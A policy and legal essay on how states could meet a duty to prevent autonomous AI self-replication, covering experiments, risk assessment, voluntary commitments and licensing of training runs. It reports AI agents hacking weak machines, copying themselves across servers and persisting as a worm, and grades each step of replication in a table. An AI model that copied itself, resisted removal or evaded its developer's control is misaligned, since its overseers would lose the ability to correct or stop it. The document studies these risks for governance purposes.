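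These were staged situations, and ordinary models show much less inclination to replicate. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), unmodified models approved a pointless copy of their own deployment in 15% of responses, compared with 53% for models trained to identify with their weights, although that training did not mention replication. Approving a copy when asked is very different from making one, but the result suggests that a developer could create the tendency by accident.

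Another objection is that the targets were too easy to break into. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says a moderately watchful company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network after every break-in. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of that size are routine where people work with AI models, and that each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, most of which are much harder to notice. O'Reilly is probably right about well-run companies, but an agent could replicate by targeting only badly run ones.

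Cost is a more serious obstacle. Air and colleagues put the rent of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000–48,000 a day. No agent has shown that it can earn that much. Stolen machines are free, but those with powerful processors are scarce and household devices are weak. Anthropic estimates that a criminal network the size of Kimwolf, with more than two million hijacked devices, could host about 133,000 copies of a small model. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* puts their combined computing power at no more than that of about 40 high-end GPUs. Defenders would also have time to act, because preparing a single copy to run took one to six days. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers infected by the earlier Mirai network, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

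These objections make it unlikely that a frontier model will escape from its developer and support a large population of copies in the near future. They apply less when a person releases an agent built on published weights, because that person gives the order to replicate and can pay the first bills and remove the model's safety training.

### When governments had notice

If a court applied the Seabed Disputes Chamber's test of plausible indications to AI, it would have to decide when the indications of replication became plausible.

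The most defensible date from which states should have known about replication risk is 18 December 2025, when the UK government published its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) alongside AISI's findings. From then on, any government could read for free that another government's testers had measured a steep rise in replication skills over two years. A claimant would probably argue for February 2025, when the press reported the first Fudan experiment, but that date is hard to defend because the paper had not passed peer review and covered only two models. A government defending itself would prefer May 2026, when Air and colleagues published a complete demonstration. AISI's doubts about success in real conditions would help a state argue that light measures were enough in December 2025, but would not excuse a state that never considered the question.

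Some governments knew more, or knew earlier. AISI had mostly shared its results within government before December 2025, so the United Kingdom can hardly claim that its knowledge began with publication. Guan and colleagues told several Canadian government bodies about their worm before publishing. In China, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, included a replication test in which an automated process kept shutting down the services the agent had deployed.

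The *Corfu Channel* rule requires more specific knowledge, since merely knowing that mines exist would not have made Albania responsible. The disclosures of July and August 2026 come closer to that standard for the United States, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic. If another test there sends agents into computers abroad, the US government will struggle to argue that the intrusion was unforeseeable. The disclosures give much weaker notice of replication, because no agent copied itself. Prompt incident reports from companies would give a government more specific knowledge.

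### Carrying out a risk assessment with public evidence

A government does not need its own laboratory to make a defensible first assessment. It could proceed as follows.

1. **List the ways replication could start or arrive.** A model could escape from a local developer, someone could release an agent built on published weights, or copies could arrive from abroad. For each route, officials should count what the country has, such as developers, data centres with powerful processors, and poorly secured household devices.

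2. **Record every test in the same form.** The record should give the model's release date, the number of attempts, successes and refusals, and whether anyone ordered the behaviour. It should also describe the safeguards and the defences of the target. Press reports belong in a separate column until officials have checked the original.

3. **Grade each step of replication separately.** An average would hide the step at which attempts fail. On the evidence to October 2026, the grades might look like this.

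| Step | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Anyone can download published weights; no public account shows an agent taking a developer's closed weights | Trivial for published models, unproven for closed ones |
| Obtain computing power and money | Agents broke into weakly protected machines (Air and colleagues; Guan and colleagues) | Computing power shown in laboratories, sustained income unproven |
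| Install and start a copy | One model copied itself through three successive servers (Air and colleagues) | Shown in laboratories |
| Keep the copy running | A worm sustained itself on captured machines for seven days (Guan and colleagues) | Shown for short periods in a laboratory |
| Resist removal | Models struggled to keep access to machines in 2025 (AISI); later test networks had few or no defences | Unproven |

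4. **Ask who would want it to happen.** METR's May 2026 study of AI companies offers a useful frame of means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that models already had all three for small unauthorised operations inside those companies, as the interviewer Robert Wiblin reports. For deliberate release the motive is a person's, so officials can leave out the disputed question of what the model would do by itself.

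5. **Allow for the age of the evidence.** Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% on the same test in releases nine months apart. An assessment should assume that the next models will do better, and say so openly.

6. **Estimate the severity from comparable events.** Guan and colleagues recall that the WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's health service in 2017 and that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage worldwide the same year. Suppose that officials put the yearly chance of an AI worm on NotPetya's scale somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $500 million a year. Even the lowest figure would justify spending $2 million a year on a measure that removed a fifth of the risk. The calculation leaves out a lasting loss of control, for which there is no comparable event, so it probably understates the severity.

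7. **Write down what the public evidence cannot show, and ask for it.** Outsiders cannot see how well a developer guards its weights or what its unreleased models can do. METR thinks that a thorough investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government with a developer on its territory can legislate for such access. Others can at least ask, and Guan and colleagues have invited governments to contact them.

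8. **Choose measures, publish the reasons and fix a review.** Given the pace of change, a review every six months seems reasonable. Some events should trigger one immediately, such as the first confirmed theft of weights by an agent, or the first replication through a well-defended network. If harm follows anyway, the dated assessment will be the state's best evidence that it weighed its options in good faith.

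## Judging whether voluntary commitments are enough

By analogy with the 2011 deep-sea mining opinion, a government that relies only on AI companies' voluntary commitments would probably not satisfy its duty to prevent autonomous replication, because a state needs laws and administrative measures of its own. These commitments can still count in the state's favour if the government checks that companies keep them and has the legal power to step in when they don't.

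### What companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024), and more joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). A company that set a threshold for autonomous replication and kept this promise would stop work on a dangerous model before it could escape.

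Companies carry out the Seoul promises through safety frameworks, documents that set out their thresholds and safeguards. Each company writes its own framework, so it chooses the thresholds and can change them.

After the incidents of July 2026, the companies made further promises. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and offered to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge.

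On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls on a model during training and use, including controls to stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
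- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord prescribes no testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The promise about hacking is relevant to replication, because an agent that cannot break into other systems has fewer places to put a copy. But none of the four layers mentions the security of model weights or sets a point at which a company must stop.

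### How well companies have kept their promises

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training and testing in 2026 without being legally required to, which is the best evidence for relying on companies. A developer that pauses loses time while its competitors carry on, so a pause is unlikely to be mere publicity. However, each company chose what to pause and when to resume. A court would also be judging the state, and a pause that the government neither ordered nor could have enforced is only weak evidence that the state, rather than the company, took care.

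Companies have also withdrawn promises. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the new version as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Its grades should be treated with caution because the institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk and, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. But anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old and new policies.

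Competition explains much of the retreat. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first. A government can partly solve this by imposing the same duty on every developer in its territory, although foreign competitors would remain free to continue.

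The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The 16 companies averaged 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

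Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. This promise matters most for replication because replication begins with obtaining the weights. The other five companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, showed evidence for only about half of the security indicators between them.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and Wang and colleagues accept that the promise was a poor fit for some signatories, which hardly develop models. A government could resolve the doubt by inspecting the measures in confidence, but the 2023 commitments included no monitoring mechanism, so nobody was responsible for doing this.

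By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure how much the companies promised, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still do little. Low scores are understandable in a young industry, but Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54% by adopting the best practices its competitors already followed.

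### What embedded evaluators add

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the monitoring that earlier promises lacked. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company has given up the right to block their reports. It may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR may publicly disclose the removal and say whether it was justified. This access is much better than METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

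OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators do not get the same access as employees.

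The evaluators' independence is also questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but whichever account is correct, employees who fear dismissal will tell an evaluator less.

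Outside researchers can still publish findings that embarrass a company. In November, in a study separate from the embedded programme, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. An Anthropic co-founder said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

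Better access cannot remove the scientific limits of testing. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often fail to predict a system's real-world behavior, and that prediction is harder when several agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

For a government, the greater weakness is that these evaluators work under agreements with the companies. The government may learn of a danger only when a report is published, and the evaluators cannot order anyone to stop. A published warning would also strengthen a neighbouring state's claim that the government knew, or should have known, about the risk. Evaluation could therefore weaken a state's legal position if the state has no power to act on the findings.

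### The 2011 ruling on contracts

The Seabed Disputes Chamber ruled that a contract cannot replace laws and administrative measures (paragraphs 223 to 226 of its opinion). A voluntary promise is usually weaker than a contract, because a government can sue a company that breaks a contract.

The ruling depends partly on the wording of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which protects a sponsoring state from liability if it has adopted laws and regulations and taken administrative measures. A contract meets neither requirement. No treaty contains an equivalent rule for AI, so a lawyer must show that the Chamber's other reasons apply to AI.

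Outsiders cannot use a contract to make a claim against the state. The same is true of a company's promise, which gives a foreign victim no right to demand that the government enforce it.

The Chamber's objection to secrecy applies less strongly to AI because companies publish their frameworks, and the text of the White House accord is public. But the study by Wang and colleagues shows that outsiders who can read a promise may still be unable to tell whether the company has kept it.

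Paragraph 239 supports the analogy better. There, the chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the need to make a company's obligations enforceable as "inherent" in due diligence. That reasoning depends less on the treaty's wording, and a court would apply the due diligence standard if it extended the duty of prevention to AI.

### The case for relying on promises

A government that prefers voluntary commitments would point to paragraphs 227 to 229, where the Chamber left it free to choose its means. The International Law Commission's Article 5 also allows for action other than legislation and administrative measures. AI changes faster than most legislatures can amend a statute, and a company can often improve its safeguards sooner than an official can draft a rule. Wang and colleagues agree that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can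 work across countries with different legal systems.

Suppose a developer promises to keep its agents off the internet during dangerous tests. The government accepts the promise, but it inspects the test machines every three months, and a statute lets a minister halt any test within hours. An inspector finds a machine connected to the internet, and the minister halts the test that afternoon. A court would probably find that the state had acted diligently, even though no law mentions internet connections. Without the statute, the minister could only have asked the developer to stop, and the developer could have refused.

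The argument therefore best supports a system in which companies' promises supply the technical detail and the law provides the power to inspect and intervene. It gives little support to relying on promises alone. Paragraph 230 also requires the state to weigh its options objectively, and a government that knows how companies have treated earlier promises would struggle to justify relying on new ones it cannot check.

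An official who wants to count voluntary commitments toward the state's duty should also insist on better ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show completion, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and allow the public to verify it. They suggest, for example, that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment. A company that had promised only to protect its model weights would instead provide a list of security measures, a date and the name of an inspector.

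### The United States as an example

The United States relies on promises at the federal level and has binding laws in three states. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the September accord relied even more on the companies, because the president presented it as corporate self-policing. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to co-ordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December.

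The federal government has some power to compel companies. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The US government could cite this order as proof that it does not depend on companies' goodwill. But the order came after release, and a model might escape from its developer during testing. Officials could not halt such a test unless they knew about it.

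The state laws come closer to what the Chamber required. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it:

- identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control;
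- protects unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised transfer;
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

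New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it too requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when it adopted SB 315. The law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and aims to increase transparency and prevent catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. All three laws also require developers to report incidents.

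The Californian law turns a company's promise into a legal duty, which meets much of the Chamber's objection to private arrangements. But the company still writes the promise, and it can change its framework significantly without the state's approval if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally withdraw a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, as long as it explained why. The revenue limit leaves another gap, since a small company could train a model that is just as able to replicate.

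International law treats these state laws as acts of the United States. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which reflects customary law, the conduct of any of a country's organs counts as the country's own, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit. The ICJ applied the same idea in *LaGrand*, a case about a German citizen whom Arizona was about to execute. Its 1999 order stated that the governor of Arizona had to comply with the United States' international undertakings.

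Under the rule, the federal government could cite California's law in its defence, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But if a dangerous developer worked in a state with no such law, the United States could not escape responsibility by blaming that state's legislature.

Federal policy has also put the state laws at risk. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Its *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah legislators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a similar bill, which then failed. A government that cited California's law in its defense while trying to have such laws struck down would struggle to persuade a court that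 it had acted in good faith.

Congress could replace the state laws without breaching the duty to prevent, because international law allows either level of government to legislate. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the Act's sponsors proposed a change in November that would let more protective state laws survive. The danger for neighbouring countries is a period in which federal law has displaced the state rules without replacing them with equally strict ones.

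Suppose that in 2027 a model escapes from a Californian developer and its copies disable a hospital in Canada. The United States could show that it had binding rules, that the developer had to follow its own framework, and that outside evaluators had access to the company. Canada would reply that the developer set its own thresholds, that nobody needed official permission to train the model, and that the federal government had no regular means of inspecting the tests. The United States would probably defeat the argument that it relied on promises alone, but it would struggle more to show that its rules were strict enough for the danger. If the state laws were no longer in force by then, it could cite little beyond a one-page accord and an export-control power that it had used after release.

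## Licensing the training of frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, but none requires a company to get permission before training a model. A licensing law would require a public authority to approve any training run above a set size before it began, and would allow the authority to halt the run later.

Approval before release would come too late if a model escaped or someone stole its weights during internal testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test.

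In pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text and has no tools, so it cannot copy itself, though somebody else could copy its weights. Once the developer starts training it to carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, it can run programs, and a gap in its isolation may let it reach other machines. The best time to intervene is therefore between these phases.

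### How a licence would work

Suppose a country requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations, and a company plans a run of 2 × 10^25. The company must apply before it starts, because the requirement applies to planned computation. The law should count every phase of training towards the total and treat linked runs as one. Otherwise the company could split the work into two equal runs and avoid the licence requirement.

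In its application, the company names the data centre and the people in charge, and explains how it will guard the weights and isolate the model. It also has to forecast what the model will be able to do, which it can do by testing smaller models trained in the same way and extrapolating. Such forecasts are unreliable, so the regulator should ask for a range and require the company to stop training if a later test result falls above it. The company has to persuade the regulator, which should refuse the licence if the evidence is poor.

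The regulator may also approve the training run with conditions. Most would be technical, such as containment and a tested means of shutdown. Others could be financial, such as paying for supervision and holding insurance against damage.

Developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds, in case a machine fails. These copies, known as checkpoints, give the regulator something to test. If the company uses 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 58 days:

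$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

If a test is due after each quarter of the run, the regulator receives a new checkpoint roughly every two weeks. An office that needs two months for a test would not report on the first checkpoint until after the run had ended. The licence should therefore also require the company to stop and wait for approval before it trains the model to use tools, and again before its own staff start using the model in their work.

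The regulator could suspend the licence if a test result exceeds the forecast, if weights leak, or if the company conceals a result. The company would keep its work, since training can resume from the last checkpoint. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, a two-week suspension costs about $6.7 million. A regulator could justify that cost on fairly weak evidence, because an escaped model would be so hard to recover.

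Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles provides for ending an authorisation when an operator breaks its terms. Withdrawing a licence is harder because the company still has the weights afterwards, so the regulator needs the power to order it to delete every copy or store it under seal. Major changes to a model that need new permission would include a much longer training run, access to the open internet and publication of the weights. Publication deserves the strictest review because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

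### What weaker rules can stop

Most of the lighter rules a state could choose instead of a licence give the regulator information but no power to act on it.

| Rule | What the company must do | What the regulator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about a planned or current run | Nothing, unless a separate law allows it to issue orders |
| Registration | Enter each run in a register and keep the entry up to date | Unregistered runs |
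| Approval before release | Pass a review before it sells or publishes the model | Sale and publication |
| Training licence | Obtain permission before the run and at set points during it | The run, training with tools, internal use, sale and publication |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, has proposed an ambitious form of registration. According to Common Dreams, his proposed law would require all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could monitor in real time. Academics, auditors and rival companies could warn of dangers they found there, which would help a state with few experts, and secret projects would be harder to run. But their warnings would have no legal effect unless an official could order the company to stop, and a detailed public register might also show thieves which data centres are worth attacking.

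Notification is still useful where a government already has emergency powers. With notice of the training run, the US Commerce Department could have asked about Anthropic's Fable 5 model months before suspending it.

### What should trigger the licence

The chief advantage of a compute threshold is that the company and the regulator can both apply it before the run begins. A common rule of thumb is

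$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Consider a model with 49 billion active parameters, and assume that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

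$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The result is 12% below 10^25, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The developer could cross it by training on 35 trillion tokens, or by using another 15% of the computation for later training with tools. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules could stop just below the threshold, so a sensible law would require registration from a much lower level, perhaps 10^24.

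A more serious difficulty is that some models that can replicate are smaller still. In Palisade Research's demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, copied itself through three servers. On the same assumption of 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the EU's figure. A threshold designed to identify frontier models can therefore miss a model with the skills for replication, although the demonstration used easy targets and does not prove that every model of this size needs a licence.

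A capability trigger would apply the licence to a model that can complete each step of replication in a standard test. This matches the danger more closely, but it cannot work alone because a model must be trained before it can be tested. It works best at the checkpoints and for bringing smaller models under supervision once they exist. The regulator should run the test itself or choose who does, because a company that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to test less thoroughly.

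Some laws, such as California's, also base their requirements on the developer's revenue. This spares universities and start-ups, but a start-up can pay for a large training run with investors' money.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, American bills often set a high compute threshold and add a cost or revenue test. The EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually. A law covers much less if it requires all its criteria to be met than if any one is enough.

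| Case | Above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25, or able to replicate in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with little revenue, 2 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model with 49 billion active parameters, 8.8 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends on the test |
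| Qwen3.6-27B, about 4.9 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered, if the test resembles Palisade's |
| Individual who adapts a published model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless somebody tests the result |

The combination in the last column is best suited to preventing replication. It still fails against an individual who has downloaded a model, because that person will not voluntarily submit it for testing.

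### Existing rules and the 2026 bills

China comes closest to licensing. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can test the model and refuse the filing, so in practice the company needs approval before release.

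The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese developer can train a model and use it internally without going through the procedure. The tests also concentrate on content, such as political speech and discrimination. A 2024 technical document that guides the assessments tells companies to be cautious about AI that could replicate itself, but includes no test for it. China already has officials who examine models and can refuse them, so it could extend its system to the training stage more easily than a country starting from nothing.

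South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. A government decree set the compute threshold for the act's safety duties at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents, but they do not need permission to train. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a small sum for a company that can afford a training run of that size.

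In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities in most areas or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

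The charter is the closest thing to a training licence in any of these texts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, and that the company could lose its authorisation. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

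The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It was still in committee in November, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its chances in a Republican-controlled Congress as poor. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an earlier, milder Senate bill that would require federal evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse.

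In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, drafted the bill. It defines superintelligence as AI able to seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system.

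Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support the bill, and that the government said it was not the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law, and this one was likely to make little further progress after the second reading scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

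Both bans on superintelligence would still allow some models that can replicate, because a model can copy itself from server to server without being superintelligent, as the Qwen experiments showed. The parts useful for preventing replication are the American charter and the British power over precursors, and an official could adopt either one without the ban.

### Whether due diligence demands a licence

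Article 6 is the best authority for a legal requirement, and the ICJ's *Pulp Mills* judgment gives it some indirect support. The Court said a state could decide what an impact assessment must contain either in its legislation or in the authorisation process for the project, which suggests the judges expected such a process to exist.

The authorities suggesting that the duty does not require prior permission are at least as strong. The ICJ's climate opinion lists seven elements of due diligence, and prior permission is not among them. The Seabed Disputes Chamber did not need to decide whether due diligence requires it, because the law of the sea already forbids a company to mine the deep seabed without a state's sponsorship and a contract with the Seabed Authority. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 6 also lets each state choose the form of its authorisation.

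A lawyer could try to fill the gap with evidence of how states handle other dangerous activities, and the most helpful example is nuclear power. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), which almost every country with nuclear power stations has joined, requires each party to run a licensing system, prohibit the operation of a plant without a licence, and be able to suspend, modify or revoke licences. But a sceptic could reply that states wrote these requirements into a treaty because customary law did not already contain them.

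The rules for laboratories are more varied. Under a 2009 EU directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, a laboratory needs the authority's written consent to work in the two highest risk classes. For work in the class below, a new laboratory notifies the authority and may start after 45 days unless the authority objects. The lowest class has lighter rules.

Under the Reservoirs Act 1975, England's main safety law for large reservoirs, an owner must employ a qualified civil engineer from an official panel to design the dam, supervise the work and certify the level to which the owner may fill the reservoir. The owner usually needs planning permission as well. A regulator could similarly let a company train a model up to a stated amount of computation, and no further until an independent expert has examined the model.

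These examples show that states often require permission for the most dangerous activities and accept other controls for the rest. Much of this law also exists to protect a state's own residents, which makes it weak evidence of what states believe they owe their neighbours.

A court would therefore probably not hold that due diligence requires a licence for every large training run, but it might well hold that a state must be able to prevent a particular run when there are plausible signs that the model could replicate and escape. California's law would not meet even this narrower requirement, because it gives no official the power to refuse or halt a run.

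### Objections to licensing

Licences are valuable, so the companies that hold them have a reason to influence the regulator and keep competitors out. CSIS notes that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, which a critic could see as self-interested. Politicians may interfere too. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column opposing the Sanders and Casar bill, warns that one agency would decide which advanced systems may proceed and that politics could influence its choices.

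The nuclear convention reduces the risk of regulatory capture by requiring an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. An AI law could do the same, and could also require the regulator to publish its reasons and allow appeals. These measures would not eliminate the risk. If a captured regulator approved a dangerous training run and the model escaped, the consequences for the state could be serious because it had permitted the run in writing.

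Regulators also know less about AI than the companies they supervise. *Bern notice* expresses doubt that Washington could oversee a technology that its own developers struggle to control. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight while the government urgently recruits experts, then making the law more detailed over time.

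That approach suits a licence well. The company would explain why its precautions are adequate, and the regulator would look for weaknesses in the explanation instead of writing a technical manual. However, Schuett and colleagues assume that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and they acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

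A company might also avoid the licence by training abroad, since it can rent chips in another country without sending staff there. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, supports a national ban but agrees that it must come with an international policy (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

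A state can reduce this evasion by licensing its own companies wherever they train, as well as anyone who trains on its territory. A company could still move its headquarters, but it would risk losing staff, investors and government contracts. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats the temptation to seek out lenient rules as one of the main reasons for states to co-operate, and finds strong benefits in common approaches to evaluating models and overseeing computing providers.

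The objection carries less weight in law. A state does not breach the duty to prevent merely because a company leaves its jurisdiction, and a government cannot excuse a lack of supervision by arguing that a neighbouring state would have supervised less.

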